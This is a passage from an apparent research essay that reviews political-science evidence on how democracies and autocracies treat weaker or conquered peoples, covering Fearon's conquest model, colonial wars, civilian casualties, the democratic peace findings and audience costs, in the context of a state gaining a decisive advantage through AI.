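However, the Free State is weak evidence of how a democracy treats conquered people, because no democracy governed it. A more useful comparison is between Leopold's rule and that of the Belgian state, which took over the Congo in 1908 after international pressure and the Belgian parliament forced him to give it up. The Congolese still had no vote, but Bueno de Mesquita judges Belgian rule a significant improvement on Leopold's, though poor by modern standards. He also thinks that governments at home constrained other European colonisers at least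 modestly. So an elected government may treat conquered people better than an absolute ruler does, even when it is not accountable to them.

The cause of that improvement is unclear. Belgium took over because of an international scandal, which began when the campaigner Edmund Morel noticed that the Congo was exporting great riches and importing little except arms. Belgium was too small to ignore the foreign governments that were watching, but a state with a decisive advantage could ignore them.

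### The value of conquest with and without equal rights

*A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (Fearon 2008) presents a model in which whether a democracy has any reason to conquer depends largely on whether it offers the conquered people equal citizenship. Belgium, for example, could have offered this to the Congolese but did not.

The model has two states of equal size. Everyone earns an income of 1 in each period but can hide it at a cost, so there is a maximum rate at which a government can usefully tax. An autocrat taxes at that rate, spends what he must on the army and keeps the rest. Citizens of a democracy tax themselves only to pay for defence. The winner of a war takes all of the loser's territory, and the fighting permanently destroys part of both countries' output.

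Suppose that the highest workable tax rate is 40 per cent, that 90 per cent of output survives a war, and that the attacker is certain to win. Suppose too that people value each extra unit of income as much as the last, and that the attacker spends nothing on defence beforehand.

| Who decides | Income before the war | Income after winning | Share of output that must survive for war to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
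| Citizens who give the conquered equal rights | 1 | 0.9 | War never pays |
| Citizens who exploit the conquered | 1 | 1.26 | More than 0.71 |
| An autocrat | 0.4 | 0.72 | More than 0.5 |

Citizens who extend equal rights to the conquered cannot tax them for their own benefit, so they gain nothing from the new territory and are left with an income of 0.9 after the war costs them a tenth. If they exploit the conquered instead, they also receive 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 in tax, which raises their income to 1.26. The autocrat collects the same 0.36 from the new territory and another 0.36 from his original subjects.

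The last column shows how much destruction each would accept. Exploiting citizens gain if 1.4 times the surviving share of output is more than 1, so they will attack if the war destroys less than 29 per cent of output. The autocrat will attack if it destroys less than half. He accepts more destruction because he loses only tax revenue when his country's output falls, whereas the citizens lose their own incomes. The difference shrinks as the tax ceiling rises. With a ceiling of 90 per cent, exploiting citizens would attack if the war destroyed less than 47 per cent of output, close to the autocrat's 50 per cent.

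In the selectorate example, a democrat's supporters gained little from plunder because they divided a fixed prize among a thousand people. But in Fearon's model, the prize grows with the number of people conquered. If the target had five times as many people, all equally productive, each exploiting citizen's income would rise from 1 to 2.7. A large electorate is therefore a weak safeguard if the spoils are an entire country or more.

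Conquered foreigners fare much better if they receive equal rights, in which case each ends up with 0.9 of the original output. Under an autocrat or an exploiting democracy, each loses 40 per cent of that in tax and is left with 0.54. Elections in the conquering country make exploitation less likely if the war would be destructive, but they do not make exploitation milder once it begins.

Even a democracy that grants equal rights to the people it conquers can have a reason to attack. If defence against a hostile autocracy costs each citizen more than 0.1, victory pays for itself by ending that expense. Fearon connects this to "liberal imperialism", or wars to replace autocracies with democracies. He notes that supporters of the 2003 Iraq war argued that removing Saddam Hussein would be cheaper than continuing to contain him. In the model, the autocrat's former subjects would see their after-tax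 incomes rise from 0.6 to 0.9, though this leaves out deaths in the war.

A decisive advantage should reduce this motive, because a state that nobody can resist needs less protection. Its government might still worry that a rival would catch up, and might treat the cost of staying ahead as a permanent defence expense.

Assuming that victory is certain also affects which regime is more dangerous. Fearon finds that when either side could lose, neither autocracies nor exploiting democracies are more dangerous in general. The autocrat gains more from winning, but he loses everything if conquered, while a conquered citizen loses only part of her income. An example using the numbers above assumes that both dislike risk, valuing income by its square root, and ignores the cost of arming. Exploiting citizens would then attack an autocracy if their chance of victory were above 68 per cent, while the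 autocrat would want at least 75 per cent. In selectorate theory, autocrats are less cautious because they often survive defeats, but few rulers survive the conquest of their whole country. Once victory is certain, the risk of conquest no longer gives the autocrat a reason for caution.

### Would a democracy grant equal rights?

Fearon's explanation for peace between democracies requires them to treat conquered people as political equals, but he notes that Britain and France denied political rights to colonial subjects well into the 1960s. The theory could be kept by redefining democracy to exclude both countries, since much of the population they ruled could not vote, but that definition would also exclude the United States before 1865, and arguably before women could vote. Fearon accepts that one could imagine a world with the ideology "Democracy for us, slavery for everyone else!" if democracy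 instead means how a state chooses its leaders at home.

Fearon suggests that a commitment to equality may have developed gradually in the powerful democracies, and that peace between them may depend on it. American politicians were already arguing about this in the 1890s. Carl Schurz, a former senator, wrote in 1893 that the constitution allowed the United States to acquire foreign territory only if it intended to admit the territory as equal states. The United States nevertheless took Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the Philippines in 1898. Hawaii became a state in 1959 and the Philippines became independent in 1946, but residents of Puerto Rico still cannot vote for president. Fearon thinks opposition from people like Schurz is partly why the United States never built a colonial empire on the European scale.

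The model also understates what the original citizens would lose by granting equal rights. Everyone in it has the same income, and defence is the only thing a government needs to provide, so the original citizens lose nothing by letting the conquered vote. Around 1900, Britain had about 40 million people and India nearly 300 million. Equal votes would have given Indians control of parliament, and they could have used it to redistribute income from Britain. Fearon makes the related point that voters in a poor democracy could gain by conquering a rich one and taxing it. When the conquerors are richer and fewer than the conquered, they lose both money and control by granting equality. A state that used AI to become far wealthier than everyone else would face this problem in an extreme form.

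The commitment also protects only people whom the state brings inside its borders. A democracy that does not want to share power with foreigners can leave them nominally independent instead.

### Colonial wars and the end of empire

Britain, France and the United States fought many colonial wars, in which the stronger state had little to fear at home. These wars are hard to reconcile with the belief that democracies are peaceful.

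Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003), in *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*, divided the record of colonial wars into colonial, imperialist and postcolonial periods. Democracies tended to take part in more of these wars, but this association disappeared once they controlled for other differences between states. A likely reason for the initial association is that some of the most democratic states also had the largest empires, and so had more colonial subjects to fight.

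After the Second World War, democracies fought colonial wars less often than non-democracies did. Ravlo et al. suggest that this may be because people in democracies changed how they saw non-Europeans. If so, democracies became more restrained as their voters came to see more people as deserving moral concern, and elections alone had not been enough to restrain them earlier.

Defenders of the claim that democracies do not fight each other argue that democracies often fight opponents they consider undemocratic. Governments in the imperial period may have seen most colonised peoples that way. This argument may preserve the claim, but it offers no reassurance to people whom democracies consider undemocratic.

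The clearest evidence in favour of democracies comes from the end of empire. Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting go without a fight*, studied decolonisation between 1900 and 1994 and found that democratic empires were significantly less likely to go to war with colonies that were gaining independence. The colony's own regime had no significant effect. This supports the case for a democratic winner, which requires that democracies behave better than autocracies toward people who have no vote in them.

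Goldsmith and He attribute most of the effect to institutional limits on the executive and less to public opinion or electoral competition. A legislature or coalition partner that can block a war might do so because it sympathises with the colony, for example, or because it objects to the cost. If the objection is mainly to the cost, it will weaken when fighting becomes cheap.

They also found that war was more likely when the colony and the empire were closer in power. A colony with no prospect of winning may just submit, so this finding does not show that an overwhelmingly strong state is safer. A record of wars leaves out what the stronger side takes without fighting, as in Arena and Nicoletti's ultimatum. A peaceful departure also does not show how an empire governed during the preceding century.

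Empires may have ended for economic reasons rather than because of regime type. In this explanation, new technology sometimes gives one group of states a large military advantage, and they expand. The advantage then declines as labour becomes more expensive and military technology changes, so holding territory by force costs more. Meanwhile, economic development lowers the return from seizing land, minerals and capital. Conquest eventually becomes unprofitable, and states that could still expand lose interest. This would explain why great powers in general stopped acquiring colonies, whatever their regimes.

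The effect of wealth is hard to separate from the effect of democracy, because the democratic empires were also mostly rich. Portugal, which fought to keep its African colonies until 1974, fits both explanations because it was a dictatorship and one of the poorest countries in western Europe. Neither explanation fits every case. France, a rich democracy, fought for nearly eight years to keep Algeria, while Franco's dictatorship in Spain let Equatorial Guinea become independent peacefully in 1968.

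These explanations involve different parts of the earlier condition, under which a leader attacks a weaker state when the gain is greater than *wc* + *n*. In the economic explanation, the gain fell and *c*, the cost of fighting, rose. Constraints on the executive would mostly raise *w*, the political weight of that cost. A wider sense of who counts would raise *n*, the reluctance to wrong people who cannot retaliate. All three could have contributed to the retreat from empire, but only an increase in *n* would continue to restrain a state if conquest became easy and profitable again. European states held colonies for centuries despite moral doubts, which suggests that *n* was often small compared with the gains.

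### Killing foreign civilians

A state that fights few colonial wars may still fight them brutally. Elections can contribute to this brutality, because voters notice the deaths of their own soldiers more than those of foreign civilians. Suppose a commander can take a town in a ground assault that kills 100 of his soldiers and 100 civilians, or bombard it first and lose 10 soldiers while killing 5,000 civilians. Bombardment saves 90 soldiers and kills 4,900 more civilians, so voters who care about both will prefer it if they value a foreign civilian's life at less than about a fiftieth of a soldier's.

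In *Restraint or Propellant* (2007), a study of wars between states from 1900 to 2003, Alexander Downes found little support for the idea that democratic norms lead states to kill fewer civilians. Democracies were significantly more likely than non-democracies to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. They also killed more civilians in wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down, than in other wars. In wars of attrition, they killed about as many as autocracies, and perhaps more.

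This is strong evidence against assuming that democracies spare foreign civilians, but it does not show that a democratic winner would kill more of them than an autocratic one. Killing on that scale takes considerable military power, and Britain and the United States had the bomber fleets to destroy German and Japanese cities. A state with a decisive advantage could also win quickly and with few losses. It would have little reason to fight a war of attrition, so its leaders would less often have to choose between the lives of their own soldiers and those of foreign civilians.

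Colonial wars are closer to that situation because one side usually had far better weapons. MacDonald (2023), in *Civilized Barbarism*, compiled 193 cases in which a European state or other great power fought a colonial war between 1816 and 2003, and compared them with existing data on wars between states.

| Share of states that | In colonial wars | In wars between states |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted civilians | 76% | 31% |
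| Intentionally killed at least 50,000 civilians within five years | 12% | 6% |

Colonial forces burned villages in 72 per cent of cases, destroyed food in 45 per cent and summarily executed prisoners in 55 per cent. These figures combine democratic and autocratic empires, so they cannot be used to compare the two. Colonial armies used violence against civilians even when they had a large military advantage. People who could not win open battles often turned to guerrilla tactics, and armies that could not find the guerrillas attacked the villages that might be feeding them. An AI-equipped army might be able to find guerrillas, which would remove one motive for punishing everyone nearby.

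From the nineteenth century to the twentieth, the share of colonial powers that targeted civilians rose from 69 to 87 per cent, and the share that carried out mass killings rose from 8 to 21 per cent. Better records of recent wars may account for some of the increase. Even so, it does not suggest that empires simply became gentler as they became more democratic at home. Ravlo and co-authors found that democracies fought fewer colonial wars after 1945, but democracies may not have fought the remaining ones more humanely.

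MacDonald's figure for civilian targeting is much higher than Downes's earlier estimate of 29 per cent, which came from a sample of 84 colonial cases. MacDonald attributes the difference to his larger sample and to newer historical research, which has uncovered serious abuses in campaigns once considered restrained, such as Britain's suppression of the Arab revolt that began in Palestine in 1936.

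He also finds that colonial powers were more likely to target civilians when they saw their opponents as racially different, which is hard to reconcile with Bueno de Mesquita's attempt to play down race. Relying on settlers also raised the risk, because settlers often wanted land and labour from the people around them, and colonial governments needed the settlers' help in wartime. Giving settlers but no one else more say in government could therefore make a colony more dangerous for most of its inhabitants, even if it made the colony more democratic by one measure.

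MacDonald cites an earlier count by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, who identified two mass killings in colonial wars after 1945, in Indochina and Algeria. France fought both wars under elected governments. MacDonald's own data contain eight mass killings in the same period, and he points to new research on Dutch atrocities in Indonesia and French repression in Madagascar. The Netherlands and France were both democracies at the time. These cases show that elections at home did not reliably prevent mass killing in the colonies. They do not show that democracies were more violent than autocracies would have been, since democracies held most of the overseas empires that remained in 1945.

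Colonial officials tried to hide such violence from the public at home. They described massacres as battles and reported that executed prisoners had been shot while trying to escape. One French official complained that people in France got "upset a little too quickly" when they heard about colonial brutality. Some voters evidently cared about people who could not vote, and officials wanted to avoid those voters' disapproval. But that disapproval could restrain a colonial army only if news of the army's actions reached home.

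## What the democratic peace finding covers

The colonial record gives outsiders little reason to rely on a democracy's voters. Research on the democratic peace looks more encouraging, and its main finding is among the best supported in international relations. People often shorten that finding to "democracies are peaceful", which is a different claim with much weaker evidence.

### Three claims about democracy and war

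The *dyadic democratic peace* is the finding that two democracies rarely, if ever, fight a war against each other. (A dyad is a pair of states.) The *monadic democratic peace* is the disputed claim that democracies are more peaceful toward all states. A third, systemic claim is that conflict becomes rarer throughout the world, even between autocracies, as democracies become more numerous or more powerful. The dyadic finding doesn't apply to an autocracy at the mercy of a dominant democracy, though that autocracy would be safer if the monadic claim were true.

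Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali tested all three in 1989, using data on disputes and wars from 1816 to 1976. According to Democracy Action Lab's research review, *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), they found no strong link between a country's regime and how often it became involved in conflict. Democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes, though they were less likely to escalate them. Pairs of democracies rarely went to war and had fewer disputes, but democracies started conflicts with non-democracies. When democratic pairs made up a larger share of all pairs, the world had more conflicts but fewer wars.

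The usual argument for the monadic claim comes from Immanuel Kant, who reasoned in 1795 that citizens who must bear the hardships of war will hesitate to start one. Later data give this only modest support. In *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict*, Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues (2017) studied who started international crises between 1951 and 2006. In an average year, a democracy started a crisis with about 3 in every 10,000 countries it could have targeted, and an autocracy with about 5. But mildly autocratic governments, with Polity scores from −5 to 0, also started crises with about 3 in every 10,000, so crises did not become steadily rarer as countries became more democratic.

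Those are raw rates. In the study's main statistical model, which controls for power, distance and trade, a more democratic state was less likely to start a crisis with a country at or above the middle of the Polity scale, and more likely to start one with a full autocracy. However, Goldsmith and colleagues cite Dan Reiter and Erik Tillman, who found that stable democracies started fewer disputes when more of the public took part in choosing leaders.

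Scholars still dispute the systemic claim. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), in *Permanent Friends?*, attribute the worldwide decline in conflict between states more to economic development than to the spread of democracy. Crescenzi and Kadera (2016), in *Built to last*, found errors in Gartzke and Weisiger's tests and, after correcting them, concluded that a materially strong community of democracies does reduce armed disputes. This is the closest the research comes to evidence that democratic superiority would benefit outsiders. But the members of a strong community can check each other, while a single dominant democracy could ignore the rest.

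### How strong the evidence is for pairs

In 1964 Dean Babst went through a list of 116 major wars fought between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. The result was suggestive, but wars are rare, and for most of that period there were few democracies to fight each other. Democracies also tend to be rich, to trade with each other and to share allies, any of which might explain the peace.

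Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated how strong a hidden cause would need to be to explain away the whole link between democracy and peace. A trait that makes two countries less likely to fight would have to be 47 times as common in democratic pairs as in other pairs. If 94 per cent of democratic pairs had it, for example, no more than 2 per cent of the others could. By this measure, the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

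This is strong evidence that no overlooked common cause explains the peace. But the only reason democracy causes the peace could be that democracies make dangerous enemies. If so, the effect would disappear once one democracy had nothing to fear from the others.

### Degrees of democracy

Most of these studies divide countries into democracies and non-democracies at some cut-off. *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace* (Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez, 2018) instead describes each pair of states by the average of their scores on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy and the gap between those scores. In data for 1900 to 2000, wars were less likely when the average was high and more likely when the gap was wide. The published version, *An interactive model of democratic peace* (2020), adds that a pair with a wide gap can still be peaceful if its average is high, and that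 a narrow gap alone is not enough for peace.

The 2018 estimates imply that the risk of war between two countries depends almost entirely on how democratic the less democratic one is. If the more democratic country becomes more democratic, their average level of democracy rises by half the change, which makes war less likely, but the gap between them widens by the whole change, which makes war more likely, and the two effects roughly cancel out. If the less democratic country becomes more democratic, the average rises and the gap narrows, and both make war less likely. A dictatorship therefore gets little or no protection from having a dominant neighbour that is democratic, while a democracy gets a great deal of protection from having such a neighbour.

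The two warring pairs with the highest averages were Poland and Lithuania in 1920 and Turkey and Cyprus in 1974. Altman and colleagues reply that Poland was the only liberal democracy among the four. Turkey invaded Cyprus five days after a coup removed the Cypriot president, so the case is a poor test of whether a strong democracy will attack a weak one. The case does show that a country can quickly lose whatever protection its institutions gave it.

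### Why democracies might spare each other

Bruce Russett argued in 1993 that democracies settle political conflicts at home by compromise and bring the same norms to their dealings with each other, but don't trust autocracies to do the same. A habit of compromise would not depend on the other side's strength. In the earlier condition, it is part of *n*, the reluctance to wrong people who cannot retaliate, so it should survive a decisive advantage.

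If democracies refuse to compromise with autocrats because an autocrat might exploit their restraint, then a democracy that nobody can exploit should show restraint toward everyone, including autocrats. The historical record is not encouraging. Sebastian Rosato objected in 2003 that democracies had fought colonial wars and that the United States had taken covert action against elected governments. Defenders of the theory replied that he had ignored selection bias, because if norms prevent most conflicts, historians will mainly see the cases in which they failed. Selection bias is a fair concern when judging a theory from a list of cases, but colonial wars were too common to count as occasional lapses.

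John Owen (1994) argued more narrowly that liberal democracies trust the states they perceive as liberal. In his account, the United States fought Britain in 1812 and Spain in 1898 because the two sides did not see each other as liberal democracies or lacked genuinely liberal features. Again, the weaker side does not need an army, but it does need a reputation in the stronger state for being liberal, and voters and leaders there may revise their opinion of a government that has something they want. Gartzke and Weisiger observe that winning an election is no longer always enough for a government to count as "liberal".

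Survey experiments suggest that voters do make this distinction. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked people in the United States and Britain about a hypothetical country that was developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether it was a democracy. Respondents were substantially less willing to support a military strike when the country was a democracy, mainly because they found it less threatening and thought attacking it was more wrong. Expectations about the cost of a strike or its chance of failure explained little of the difference.

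The moral objection is good evidence that the target could keep some protection even after it can no longer fight back. The other reason is less durable. A state with a decisive advantage has little to fear from any country, so a weak democracy could no longer gain much by seeming less threatening than a weak autocracy. Using these results to compare winners is also complicated by a later experiment, cited by Goldsmith and colleagues, in which Chinese citizens were also significantly less willing to attack a democracy. The attitude is evidently not limited to people in democracies, though in China no opposition party can use it against the government.

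That opportunity for the opposition is central to Goldsmith and his co-authors' explanation, which is political competition. Leaders who face an organised opposition avoid decisions that it could easily criticise. An attack on a democracy is easy to criticise because it looks illegitimate, the government could probably have negotiated a settlement, and democracies are harder and more expensive to defeat. The study estimates that, in pairs of neighbours already at high risk of conflict, a country's annual chance of starting a crisis with a full democracy falls by about 3 percentage points when the country moves from low to high competition. That is a large effect, since the average chance for neighbouring countries is only 1.1 per cent.

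A decisive advantage would remove the fear of a difficult war. It would also weaken the complaint about negotiation, because a state that cannot resist will usually accept a settlement, however bad. The opposition could still make the charge of illegitimacy. But oppositions sometimes accuse leaders of being too soft, as Richard Nixon did when he called Harry Truman's administration soft on communism. A leader who declined to take something valuable from a helpless country might face a similar accusation.

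Russett also pointed to institutional checks. Legislatures, courts and public debate slow decisions to use force and leave time for a peaceful solution. (A related explanation, known as audience costs, is that voters make democratic leaders' threats more believable.) The evidence on checks is mixed. Goldsmith and his co-authors found no sign that constraints on the executive made states less likely to start crises with democracies, and their estimate pointed the other way. They found no effect of broad political participation either. But in Goldsmith's earlier work with He, constraints on the executive accounted for most of the restraint that democratic empires showed toward departing colonies. Research with V-Dem's data also finds that checks between branches of government and a strong civil society matter more than elections do.

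Whatever their average effect, checks protect a weak state only if someone objects during the delay they create, and an operation that is over within hours may leave no time for that.

### Wealth and great powers

Some scholars accept that democracies rarely fight each other but don't think democracy is the cause. Erik Gartzke's "The Capitalist Peace" (2007) attributes the pattern to economic development, open financial markets and shared interests. Wealth in advanced economies is largely mobile or intangible, so an invader cannot easily seize it, and financial ties give governments ways to settle disputes without force.

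This explanation applies even when the target is weak, but it depends on what the target owns. An attacker would gain little from conquering a small country that earns its income from software and banking, a protection that a country whose wealth is copper or oil in the ground would not have.

The democratic peace held when Goldsmith and colleagues added measures of trade and development to their model. In a related argument, Mousseau attributes peace to economies that depend heavily on contracts, which he identifies by their spending on life insurance. Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett replied in 2013 that more than 90 per cent of the values for this central measure were statistical estimates filling in for missing data. According to *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, a summary of their paper, they ran 144 alternative versions of the analysis and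 found robust support for the democratic peace.

Patrick McDonald (2015) argues that great powers produce both democracy and peace through their bargains over spheres of influence. In his account, there was no special democratic peace during the Cold War, because pairs of autocracies were as peaceful as pairs of democracies. Goldsmith and his co-authors tested this by controlling for alliances with great powers and leaving out several influential countries, along with every democracy that emerged after the Cold War. Democracies were still less likely to start crises with each other, including during the Cold War. These tests cover only the start of a crisis, so McDonald could still be partly right about which crises become wars.

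If he is right, a dominant democracy would keep the peace among its clients because it was dominant, and a dominant autocracy might do the same. Such a peace can be harsh. The Soviet Union's European allies did not go to war with each other, but Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968.

### When democracies have no common enemy

Gartzke and Weisiger argue that democracies have cooperated because they had autocracies to fear. In their account, quarreling is too dangerous for democracies when they are few and vulnerable. As autocracies become scarce or weak, democracies need each other less and their remaining differences matter more, even if democracy itself doesn't change. This is the possibility that matters most for a dominant democracy.

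They illustrate the idea with a computer simulation in which "democracies" and "autocracies" are identical except for their labels. Each state also has a position on one other issue. States prefer others to resemble them, but they give less weight to regime type as their own type becomes more common, and in each round one state may conquer another and change its regime. When democracies made up between 3 and 46 per cent of the states, roughly the historical range, pairs of democracies came into conflict 0.57 per cent of the time, pairs of autocracies 0.83 per cent and mixed pairs 3.7 per cent. Across all possible shares of democracies, the rates for the two kinds of matching pair were almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.78 per cent. So what looks like a peace special to democracies can arise simply because democracies have been the minority.

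They then examined real disputes between 1816 and 2000. As the share of countries that were democracies rose from its lowest level to its highest, the estimated chance of a dispute between two democracies almost tripled, though only to about 6 in 10,000 a year. They repeated the test with democracies' share of the world's military and economic capabilities, which is closer to the situation of a dominant democracy. The table shows what those estimates imply for full democracies and full autocracies.

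| Democracies' share of world capabilities | Odds of a dispute between two democracies, relative to the top row | Odds for a democracy and an autocracy, relative to two democracies at the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 1.0 |

By the last row, two democracies are as likely to have a dispute as a democracy and an autocracy, partly because disputes between democracies and autocracies become much rarer. That might mean that strong democracies treat weak autocracies better, or equally that weak autocracies stop resisting, as in Arena and Nicoletti's ultimatum, where the stronger side gets what it wants without a fight.

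These numbers are sensitive to modeling choices. The statistical model makes the risk rise equally for any two countries with the same score, including two full autocracies, although the theory implies that autocracies should grow closer as they become scarce. When Gartzke and Weisiger allowed for the passage of time in the version based on the number of democracies, the rise in disputes between similar regimes was no longer statistically significant, though the gap between similar and dissimilar pairs still narrowed. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett corrected what they considered errors and found that pairs of democracies had become *more* peaceful as democracy spread. Crescenzi and Kadera conclude that democracy within a pair reduces conflict once the "difference" variable is interpreted properly.

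The critics probably have the stronger statistical argument. But their evidence comes from a period when democracies always had powerful rivals, so it cannot show how democracies would treat each other if one of them did not need the others' help.

This could matter because a government that bullies a fellow democracy risks losing that democracy's bases, soldiers or diplomatic support in the next confrontation with a common enemy. In the simple condition used earlier, that loss is part of *c*, the harm that the target and its friends can inflict, even if the target is far too weak to fight. A decisive advantage removes that part of *c*. In *Fading Friendships* (2012), a companion study of alliances, Gartzke and Weisiger argue that the incentives binding democratic allies together weaken as democracy becomes common. Amodei's coalition of democracies would rely on those incentives during the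 race with China, and winning would remove one of the main ones.

### Who the finding protects

Even if the dyadic democratic peace is fully causal and would survive a decisive advantage, it protects only other democracies. V-Dem estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. If the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people, were the dominant state, the peace would therefore cover only about a quarter of the people outside it.

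The figure depends heavily on India, which has nearly 18 per cent of the world's population. V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy since 2017, meaning it holds multiparty elections that fall short of democratic standards. If India counted as a democracy, the share of people living in autocracies would be a little over half. On Owen's theory, India's safety would depend on how the dominant state's leaders and voters viewed the Indian government, not on how V-Dem classified it.

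An autocracy that democratised would gain some protection, but a dominant state might not wait for this to happen. Democracies have a record of starting conflicts with autocracies, so an autocracy's citizens would have little reason to feel safe in the meantime.

### A strong democracy and a weak one

The hardest case for the dyadic finding is a dominant democracy that wants something from a weak one, such as a mineral deposit or a strategic island. There is some evidence that the weak state's regime would help protect it. Tures (2001), in *Democracies as Intervening States*, found that liberal countries intervened in free states less often than they would have if they had chosen targets regardless of regime. This suggests that the peace extends to some uses of force below the level of war.

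Christopher Layne is more sceptical. In 1994 he examined four crises in which democracies came close to war and concluded that power and national interest, rather than shared values, explained how they ended. In one of the four, the two sides were very unequal. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, because Germany had fallen behind on its First World War reparations. All three countries were democracies. The Treaty of Versailles had reduced the German army to 100,000 men, so Germans resisted with strikes and non-cooperation, and the occupying troops killed more than a hundred civilians.

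The standard lists of wars do not include the occupation of the Ruhr, so the occupation does not count against the democratic peace finding, but it still harmed the people who lived there. France withdrew in 1925, after a financial crisis had left it dependent on American and British lenders who wanted a settlement. A state with a decisive advantage would not need anyone's loans, so lenders could not pressure it in the same way.

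Iceland did much better against Britain in the last of the Cod Wars. In 1975 Iceland, which has no army, extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers, and British and Icelandic vessels repeatedly rammed each other. Iceland then threatened to close the NATO base at Keflavik, which the alliance used to track Soviet submarines, and in 1976 Britain accepted the new zone.

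In the Cod Wars, Britain used far less than its full strength against Iceland, perhaps because Iceland was a democracy or because fishing rights were not worth a war. But Iceland got what it wanted largely because Britain and its allies needed the NATO base there to track Soviet submarines. Without that need, Iceland would have had to rely on British restraint.

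## Audience costs and promises of restraint

A weak country that depended on a dominant state's restraint would want assurance that the restraint would last. Many political scientists believe that democracies make more credible commitments than autocracies, because voters can punish a leader who breaks a commitment. *Audience costs* are the political damage a leader suffers for publicly making a threat or promise and then not keeping it. Most research on them concerns threats, but the weak country would need to believe a promise.

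### How a public threat becomes credible

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) models an international crisis as a contest of endurance between two states that want the same prize. At every moment, each leader can escalate, back down or attack. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and if either attacks, both suffer the harms of war. A leader who backs down also incurs audience costs, which grow the longer the public confrontation lasts.

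Suppose that each leader would lose 12 points by going to war, and that the audience costs of backing down rise by 3 points a week for a democrat and 1 point a week for an autocrat. After four weeks, the democrat would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, so from then on she will not back down. The autocrat would not reach that point until the twelfth week. In week four he would lose 12 points by fighting but only 4 by backing down, so he would back down. Because he can foresee this, he does better to back down at the start, before any audience costs build up. The democrat gets the prize because she would be the first to become committed to fighting.

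In this example, each leader knows how damaging war would be for the other. In Fearon's full model, leaders know this only about themselves, and they learn about each other during the crisis. Leaders who are unwilling to fight tend to back down early, before retreat becomes more damaging, so a leader who keeps escalating is probably willing to fight. Democracies should send clearer signals because their leaders risk more by bluffing. Fearon also found that observable military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, since both leaders will have taken it into account beforehand.

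High audience costs can be a disadvantage. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, changed Fearon's model so that some leaders never back down and others bluff by imitating them. If stubborn leaders are common enough, or the prize is small compared with the cost of war, the state whose audience costs rise faster does worse. If war would cost twice what the prize is worth, for example, this happens when each side thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will never back down.

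Kenneth Schultz proposed another reason to believe democratic threats, one that does not require voters to punish anyone. An opposition party knows something about the country's readiness for war and wants to win the next election. It will usually support a threat that the government has good reason to carry out, because opposing a popular war would lose votes, and it will criticise a threat that could lead to an unpopular war. Foreign governments can therefore judge how seriously to take a threat by whether the opposition supports it. During the Suez crisis, Cairo Radio regularly broadcast the speeches of Hugh Gaitskell, Britain's Labour opposition leader. Lord Salisbury complained in 1957 that Labour's speeches had weakened Britain in the eyes of Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

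Schultz found that foreign governments resisted threats from democracies less often than threats from other states. This fits his theory better than the view that democratic institutions mainly constrain leaders. If that view were right, foreign governments would resist democratic threats more often, in the hope that the leader could not carry them out.

### Do audiences punish leaders?

Michael Tomz tested whether voters impose audience costs by asking Americans about a hypothetical invasion of one country by another. Some respondents read that the US president stayed out, while others read that the president threatened to send troops but did not. The United States did nothing to stop the invader in either version, but respondents disapproved more of the president who had made an empty threat.

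Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later distinguished two reasons for such disapproval. Some people dislike inconsistency, while others dislike that the leader threatened force at all. Only the first reason gives a leader an incentive to carry out the threat.

*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) compares backing down with fighting as well as with staying out. It finds that a president can raise audience costs so high that he would rather fight a war he will not win than back down. This makes threats very credible, but a democratic leader may then attack a country mainly because he has publicly said he would.

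Citizens of autocracies can react in similar ways. In survey experiments in China, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that people disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of vague tough talk even when the government didn't act on it. The Chinese government can also use public anger as a signal by allowing nationalist protests, which would be risky to suppress later.

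Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that audience costs require a group, not necessarily voters, that can remove the leader, disapproves of empty threats, and has power that foreigners can see. Senior officials in a ruling party can be such a group if the leader does not control the secret police or decide whether they keep their jobs. In 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader after securing the cooperation of the KGB, and nearly all of them kept their posts. North Korean officials had no such security under Kim Il Sung, who once purged 17 of the Politburo's 26 members.

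Weeks tested this argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She estimated how often targets responded with military action, after allowing for power, distance, alliances and the issue at stake. A low rate suggests targets took the threats seriously.

| Government making the challenge | Estimated chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
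| Monarchy in which the royal family shares power | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Regime dominated by one person | 48% |

Democracies appeared to have an advantage in credibility because earlier researchers grouped all autocracies together. If Weeks is right, a commitment from a collective party leadership could be as credible as one from an elected government. How often an autocracy goes to war also depends on which kind it is.

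### Little trace in the historical record

Historical research gives audience costs much less support than the experiments do. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for them in past crises and found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for not carrying out a threat. People who worried about their country's honour did so largely whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence that audience costs affected them.

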